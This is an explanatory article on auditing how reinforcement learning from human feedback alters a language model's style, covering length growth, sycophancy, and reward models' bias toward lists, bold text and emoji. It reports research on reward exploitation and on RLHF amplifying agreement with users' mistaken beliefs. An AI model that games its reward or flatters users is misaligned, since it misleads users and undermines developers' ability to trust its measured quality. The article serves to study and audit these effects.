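# Auditing how reinforcement learning changes a language model's writing style

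## How reinforcement learning changes style, and what an audit has to show

A large language model writes by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its style depends heavily on the training it gets after it has learned to predict. In reinforcement learning, which is one part of that later training, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful, more accurate or safer, and it also changes their prose. A model may write longer answers, use more lists and emoji, hedge more, flatter the user, or repeatedly use an odd word.

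Surface features are properties like these, which can vary while the substance of an answer stays the same. Stylistic drift is a change in how often these features appear from one version of a model to another, and amplification is an increase caused by training. To show amplification, an auditor has to know what happened to the model at each stage.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues a prompt rather than answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive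 orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers show the model prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to reproduce the answers token by token. This already affects the model's style, because it also learns the habits of whoever wrote the answers, which is now often another model.

Then come the preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to one prompt, and a human rater (or, often now, another model) picks the better. Developers train a reward model on many such choices so that it can score answers nobody has rated. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference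 between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A reward gap of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, and a gap of 0.5 to about 62%, both of which are slight preferences.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy (the model in training) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the updates shift the policy toward whatever scored well. Each score covers a whole answer and doesn't show which sentence or bullet point earned it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made this sequence standard. By Lambert's count, its training used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for comparisons, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

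Later methods vary the last steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. With verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by checking the answer against a known solution or running the code against tests. Commercial developers combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes a weighted set of reward signals that cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

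### Which model counts as "before"

An auditor can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a chat model's style by comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint, the model exactly as it was when that stage began. Developers of open models often publish the base model, but a comparison with it mixes the effects of every later training stage. Many of the base model's outputs are also not answers, so a count of their lists or hedges partly measures the web pages the model learned from.

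This choice can reverse an audit's conclusion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of two training lines. The Think line trains the model to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line trains it to answer directly. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

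| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

An auditor who had only the base model and the finished Think model would see a 62% loss of variety in meaning and might well blame reinforcement learning, which in fact increased variety slightly. These figures can't be used to judge how preference-based training affects style, because variety of meaning is not a surface feature and this reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. The one hint about style in the data is that the reinforcement learning stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, even in the Think line, where meanings became slightly more varied.

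A finding about how each training stage affects one model may not hold for another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the breadth of the output distribution in story writing for two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

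An audit needs the checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning, and which ones these are depends on the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open base models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. In OLMo 2, DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the "before" model is the DPO checkpoint. In Apertus, reinforcement learning directly follows supervised fine-tuning and two more stages come after it, so the "after" model is the reinforcement learning checkpoint rather than the finished model.

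Comparing even the right pair of checkpoints does not fully establish what caused a change in style. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats such comparisons as observational because they do not isolate any single training objective. A reinforcement learning stage introduces its own prompts, reward and algorithm together, and it starts from a model already shaped by earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses the influence of earlier stages by training the same models along five paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and DPO after it, but auditors of a finished commercial model cannot do this.

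### How a small bonus becomes a habit

Most preference-based training does not maximise reward alone. It subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally the starting checkpoint. For each prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$. It is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy often writes things the reference model would hardly ever write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

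This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

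$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy is the old one, reweighted. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same equation as an update of beliefs, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Now take a surface feature, say a closing emoji, that appears in a share $p$ of the starting checkpoint's answers. Suppose it adds $\delta$ to the reward, and suppose everything else that affects the reward has the same distribution in answers with the emoji and answers without it. Add up the new probabilities within each group and divide one total by the other. $Z$ cancels, and so does everything else except the bonus:

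$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the emoji appears in 5% of answers before training (odds of 1 to 19) and $\beta = 0.1$. If $\delta = 0.2$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the share rises to about 28%. If $\delta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$ and the share rises to about 89%.

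On the Bradley–Terry scale, a bonus of 0.2 means that raters would pick the emoji version 55 times in 100. Few raters would notice such a slight preference in themselves, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it raises the share of answers with emoji from 5% to more than 25%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 with the same bonus raises that share to 74%. An auditor who knows the reward model but not $\beta$ can predict the direction of the drift but not much about its size.

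The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the penalty applies throughout with the starting checkpoint as reference, that the bonus is the same in every answer, and that other things are equal. The last assumption is the weakest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, without it, the share of answers with any yes/no feature rises on a given prompt exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's answers with the feature than among those without it. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) This average is very sensitive to a few high rewards. For example, suppose every answer without the feature gets a reward of 0.1, while nine in ten answers with it get 0 and the other one in ten get 0.6. The feature then has the lower average reward, 0.06 against 0.1, but with $\beta = 0.1$ its odds still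 rise about fifteenfold, which would take it from 5% of answers to 44%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. With more answers to choose from, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This test selected among finished answers and didn't train the model, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They also report that a checkpoint tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its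 supervised counterpart.

Real training departs from the formula in several ways. Under the formula, a word found in one answer in 10,000 would climb to about 1.5% of answers with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong rewards on very improbable outputs have little effect over a limited training run, so a flawed reward may barely change how often such a rare word appears. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small $\beta$, a model that cannot represent the ideal optimum tends to collapse onto a few acceptable outputs, so a feature could end up in every answer without a large bonus. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, as Lambert notes, which leaves no $\beta$ to put in the formula.

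### What an audit has to show

An audit has to establish what changed, which training signal caused the change, and whether the change helps users. Good evidence on one of these questions may be no help in answering the others.

To find out what changed, an auditor can use output diffing, which means giving both models the same prompts with the same sampling settings and looking for systematic differences between the answers. The auditor can count features they already have in mind. To find others, they can use an LLM judge, a language model that reads two answers and reports how they differ or which is better. A judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but it has biases. Lambert mentions that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers and text that resembles its own.

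Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a list of numbers into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The input can be a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, or the list an embedding model assigns to a finished text. The few nonzero entries often match something a person can name, such as an apology or a numbered list, and the auditor compares how often each entry is nonzero for the two models. People choose the names by interpreting examples, so each name is a hypothesis to test. Model diffing is the wider term for any method that finds differences between two models, inside them or in their outputs.

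The cause is harder to identify, because a feature can become more common without being rewarded itself. If correct solutions tend to come in numbered steps and the reward goes to correct solutions, numbered steps will spread even when numbering doesn't affect the reward. Edited pairs help to test whether the feature itself is rewarded. The auditor takes one answer, makes a second version that differs as far as possible only in the feature, and scores both with the reward model. The difference in scores is a direct estimate of $\delta$ for that answer. The edit rarely isolates the feature perfectly, since removing a hedge, for example, also shortens the answer. Shapira and colleagues scored a looser kind of pair, agreeing and correcting answers that share a prompt but differ in much more than agreement. Where several reward signals act together, a score from one of them is weak evidence of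 the cause, and the convincing test is to repeat the training from the same checkpoint without the suspect signal. Usually only the developer can do that.

An auditor can't use the reward to judge whether users benefit, because the reward itself is in doubt. Reward exploitation means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to track. Under heavy optimisation, quality can even fall while the reward rises. To detect reward exploitation, an auditor needs an independent outcome, which is a measure of quality that wasn't used in training, such as correctness against a known answer.

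An audit has to make that judgement for each answer, or at least for each type of prompt. A warning that symptoms can have several causes is useful to someone who asks about chest pain, but a similar warning in an answer about the boiling point of water at sea level adds unwarranted doubt. A reward model that rewards caution in both cases will amplify both, so the overall rise in hedging will combine an improvement with an exploit. Readers' preferences also differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose.

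Karouzos and colleagues faced a similar problem with diversity, and their method would also suit style. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the lost variety was still missing among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%. The rest of the loss came from producing fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement. Creative writing has no answer key, so they used an LLM judge. It rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, although variety had fallen by 63%. Some of that result may reflect the judge's bias toward certain kinds of prose.

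Shang and colleagues show that an error in the reward can be harmful, harmless or even useful, depending on the policy it acts on, so finding an error is not enough to establish harm. If a policy is much more likely to write a mediocre answer than an excellent one, a reward that scores the mediocre answer too low can keep training from stalling on it and help the policy reach the excellent answer sooner than a correct reward would.

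## Longer answers: how much of the reward gain is length?

Length is the easiest surface feature to count, and researchers noticed early that answers grew longer under preference-based reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. They compared each trained policy with its starting checkpoint, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 7B, so their results isolate the reinforcement learning stage.

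### One experiment on three datasets

They ran the same experiment on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, which was told to make one reply in each pair worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then trained the policy against it with PPO.

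| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise from some prompts needing longer answers than others. They are much stronger than the preference data's mild bias toward longer answers would suggest. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs. On most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. When it was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, whether it was right or wrong. The reward models seem to have learned much of what they did from a small group of easy, length-biased examples.

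WebGPT's 55.7% preference for longer answers corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.23. By the formula from the previous section, even this bonus would multiply the odds of a long answer over a short one by about 300 at these runs' KL coefficient of 0.04.

### Splitting the gain in two

Suppose that before training, 80% of answers are short and average a reward of 1.0, while 20% are long and average 2.0. The overall average is 1.2. After training, 30% are short and average 1.1, while 70% are long and average 2.1, so the overall average is 1.8.

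To split this gain of 0.6, keep the old scores and change only the mix of lengths. The average becomes 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.7. The shift to long answers therefore accounts for 0.5 of the gain, and better scores at a given length account for the other 0.1. In general, if a share $p_b$ of answers falls in length band $b$ before training and $q_b$ after, and the band's average reward goes from $r_b$ to $r'_b$, then

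$$\Delta R = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\, r_b + \sum_b q_b\, (r'_b - r_b)$$

The first sum is the effect of the shift in length and the second is the gain within bands.

When some bands improve more than others, the split depends on how the bands are weighted. If short answers had instead risen from 1.0 to 1.5 while long ones stayed at 2.0, the total gain would be 0.65. Weighting the bands by the new mix of lengths attributes 0.15 of that gain to improvement within bands, while weighting them by the old mix attributes 0.40. Singhal and colleagues set the weights by pooling both models' answers, which would give 0.275 here.

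With bands 20 tokens wide, gains within bands made up 2% of the reward improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the two models' answers barely overlapped in length, which left few bands in which to compare them. Tripling the KL coefficient kept the policy's lengths closer to the starting checkpoint's and raised the WebGPT figure to 15%. On Stack, the starting checkpoint was already writing answers close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to gain reward by adding length.

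### Rewarding length alone

In another test, they threw away the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from commercial language models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting checkpoint's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average answer length in tokens in parentheses. For the last row, the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt with the starting checkpoint and kept the longest, without any training.

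| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. On WebGPT it did so with half as many tokens, which suggests that much of the length added under the learned reward didn't improve the answers, at least as measured by this judge.

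Even if the judge likes long answers, that can't fully explain the length-only policy's results, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers did worse than the policy's answers despite being longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy could only lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

If they are right, some of the added length was useful, and the decomposition can't detect this. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and only the long answers warn that a reset erases the saved settings. Shifting toward long answers would be a real improvement, but the decomposition would assign all of it to length. A 98% length share therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the gain was reward exploitation. Gains within a length band may also come from some other surface feature, such as a more confident tone. Whether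 users who followed the answers succeeded would be a suitable independent measure of how much of the gain was exploitation.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues applied some of their remedies at the PPO stage. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and removing overlong answers from training each cut the average answer length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. All of these policies still wrote longer answers than the starting checkpoint, and they won 45% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. An explicit length penalty made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward stopped rising. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

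Changing the preference data worked better on one dataset, Stack. The researchers discarded pairs until, for each size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting checkpoint's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the same balancing left a reward model that was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

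### Taking length out of the reward

Later methods treat the reward as a sum of a quality part and a length part, and try to remove the second. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, or heads. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the loss pushes the length head to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head not to:

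$$|\rho(r_Q, \mathrm{len})| - \rho(r_L, \mathrm{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, $r_Q$ is the quality score, and $r_L$ is the length score. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked, an ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when it was the longer one and 39.3% when it was the shorter one. ODIN's quality head did so 82.4% and 45.4% of the time. The gap narrowed, but the quality head was still wrong more often than right when people had preferred the shorter answer. Eight students also compared policies whose answers had about the same average length, and they preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Without similar lengths, the students' own taste for long or short answers could have decided the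 result.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They score a large set of answers, estimate the average reward at each length with a regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length, and subtract that average from each answer's score. Suppose a 400-word answer scores 2.4 and a 100-word answer scores 1.9. If answers of about 400 words average 2.2 and those of about 100 words average 1.3, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

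The method assumes that the length bias changes gradually and that there are enough answers at every length. It also assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which is much harder to defend. If long answers are better, the regression subtracts the reward for that quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues provide a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but an auditor would need outside evidence to choose its value.

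The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, by an average of 3.1 points across 33 models. The researchers also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, starting from the finished chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct. Average answer length grew from 1,967 characters to 2,404 with one reward model's original scores, but fell to 1,867 with the corrected scores. A flat penalty per character did nearly as well in this case, but it had no effect on the rankings of another reward model whose scores were on a different scale.

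Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, so that the relationship can take any shape. They then retrain the reward model, which they call FiMi-RM, to keep predicting preferences while its scores stop correlating with the small network's predictions. In their data, reward rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, rose more slowly up to 200, and showed no clear trend beyond that. A fixed penalty per token would therefore lower the scores of very long answers by more than their length had raised them.

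The table shows how often three reward models, all built on Qwen2.5-7B, picked the preferred answer in their test.

| | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

FiMi-RM is the least biased by length and the least accurate overall. Its accuracy is lower partly because the preferred answers in the test pairs tend to be longer, which gives a biased model an advantage. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may prefer more detail, in which case the right correlation between reward and length isn't zero.

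### Length-controlled win rates

Judges that evaluate finished models need a similar correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its second version fits a regression to GPT-4's choices, with terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

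One way to test length control is to tell the same model to be brief or verbose and see how far its win rate moves. Huang and colleagues report that a measure of this movement, averaged over five models, fell from 27.9% on the original benchmark to 11.0% with length control. Length control also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.98 on one version of the leaderboard, though only from 0.944 to 0.953 on a later one.

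By this measure, Llama 3 scored 51.4% after DPO with corrected rewards, 41.8% after DPO with the original rewards, and 23.9% before DPO. But the corrections to the reward and the evaluation both treat an advantage from length as bias, so this comparison would not reveal a loss if some of the removed length was useful.

### Growth without a biased reward

Answers can also get longer when the reward depends only on correctness. Many reasoning models are trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and computes an advantage for each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original version of GRPO divides this advantage by the answer's length to get each token's share of the update.

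Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token of a wrong answer gets a push of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000, so wrong answers drift longer. Among right answers, the same division favors short ones.

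They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. There was no supervised stage, so reinforcement learning started from the base model. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Dividing by length probably caused some of the growth that developers had attributed to deeper reasoning.

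Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same division in five popular open-source PPO implementations, including TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used. Some of the growth in length in the 2023 experiments may therefore have come from the code. The code can't have been the main influence on length everywhere, since answers on Stack became shorter than the starting checkpoint's when only the preference data changed.

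Later papers disagree about how much the division matters. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned from right ones alone, which supports the explanation. In a very small measurement in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left right ones at 212. But in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of right and wrong answers on length largely cancel out in GRPO. They see a bigger problem in GSPO, a related algorithm that discards whole answers from an update when their probability has changed too much. In practice it discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining pressure is mostly toward shorter answers. With all other settings equal, the same vision-language model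 wrote longer answers under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO.

Dividing by a constant doesn't guarantee stable lengths either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers kept growing even on questions the model had answered correctly from the start. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added very little reward. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to a loss that counts every token equally, which gives long answers more total credit. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation behind Dr. GRPO, in which equal weight per token gives the correct gradient of the expected reward, so the growth may have another cause.

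The training questions matter too. Under GSPO, Liu, Yin and colleagues saw answers shrink when they trained on one set of image-based questions and grow when they added harder mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, where the base model averaged 668 tokens. Policies that learned from a reward model averaged 400 tokens when trained on mathematics and 729 when trained on chat. Policies that learned from a program that checks answers averaged about 440. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer became shorter during reinforcement learning for two models. Some of their early answers had been repetitive and had run out of tokens before reaching a solution.

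### What happens when training penalises length

Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so developers now often subtract from the reward for each extra token. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on code, with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. For each model, all the training runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in how they controlled length.

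Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. With the best length penalty, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote answers of about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Without a penalty, it wrote answers of more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did at least as well without a penalty as with the best one.

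To explain the decline, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer was right on more problems as length increased, even where average accuracy was falling. The individual answers had become more scattered. If the share of right answers to a problem drops from 90% to 60%, the most common answer is still right, but a user who receives only one answer is more likely to get a wrong one. The same increase in length can therefore help a system that takes a vote among many answers and hurt one that answers once.

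A badly designed length penalty can also shift the growth to answers it doesn't cover. The reward in *Residual Advantage* (2026) penalised length only in correct answers. In a single training run, correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. An auditor who looked only at correct answers would have judged the penalty a success. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a policy that answered questions about sound wrote ever longer answers when the researchers removed the length penalty from their reward. Under plain GRPO on the same task, answers shrank almost to nothing as the policy stopped showing any reasoning.

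## Lists, bold text and emoji: from annotators' choices to the model's habits

Chat models format their answers with Markdown, plain-text symbols that chat interfaces display as headings, lists and bold text. A short program can count both these symbols and emoji in the answers that annotators chose, the answers that a reward model favors and the trained policy's output. Auditors can therefore trace formatting from the preference data to the finished model and the public rankings.

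### What annotators chose

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first finds how paired answers tend to differ, then tests which of these differences predict the annotators' choices. Most analyses of preference data test only features chosen in advance, such as length or flattery, so they can't find any others. Movva, Milli and colleagues applied their method to seven preference datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

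In the first step, an embedding model turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent each difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which of the two answers has more of it.

The second step is to name the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two answers differ. Another model then reads 300 more pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits that description better. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.

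The third step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. Because length has its own term, $b_j$ reflects how strongly the feature is associated with the annotators' choice among pairs with the same length gap.

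In the Chatbot Arena data, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. This is the difference between pairs in which the first answer has more formatting and pairs in which the second does, so in an otherwise even contest the more formatted answer would win about 59.5% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.38 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a reward model learned a bonus of this size, training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would multiply the odds of formatting by about 47.

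Averaged over the datasets, the features together achieved 67% of a reward model's gain over chance in predicting the annotators' choices. They did so even though only about four were active per pair and the reward model was a fine-tuned network with 3 billion parameters. The remaining third is a reason for auditors to be cautious, because a reward model also learns preferences that the named features don't cover.

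Movva and colleagues don't claim that formatting caused the votes. Arena's pairs come from different models, and the regression doesn't control for which models wrote them, so if better models also use more Markdown, the Markdown coefficient will include the effect of their quality. A reward model can learn the association whether or not it is causal. In another dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on those choices might also penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

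In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided the annotators as much. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would train the policy to give lists even to people who prefer paragraphs.

### What reward models learned

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether formatting itself attracts reward. For each feature, they made 200 pairs by removing the feature from answers that contained it, then had several models judge the two versions. The table shows how often each judge favored the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge unaffected by the feature would score about 50%.

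| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Their only data on people were counts from about 50,000 Arena votes, which show milder preferences. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%, and emoji in 0.73% and 0.62%.

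In the reward model FsfairX, a slight imbalance in the training data became a strong preference. Bold text appeared in 2.4% of the preferred answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones, and FsfairX favored the bold version in 95.5% of edited pairs. Emoji were slightly rarer in the preferred answers (0.49% against 0.61%), and FsfairX favored the emoji version only 15% of the time. A model trained with FsfairX would probably use fewer emoji, while one trained on GPT-4's judgements would use more.

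These win rates show how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. When two answers differ in only one feature, even a tiny bonus decides the comparison, so a 98% win rate is compatible with a very small $\delta$. An auditor needs the differences in score to predict how far the policy will drift. An average over 200 pairs can also hide variation between topics. For example, another Skywork reward model's preference for lists depends on the subject.

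OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several biases other than those toward bold text and lists. Its preference for bold text weakened, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%. Correcting some biases did not prevent another from growing, so an auditor should repeat the whole set of tests after each correction.

Formatting can also outweigh substance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers gave the same correct solution to a question about the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous answer until the researchers added bold text to the other.

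Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RM-Bench*, to measure whether style can outweigh an error. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer or, if the prompt is about safety, a suitable and an unsuitable one. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. A comparison is easy if the right answer has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the richer style.

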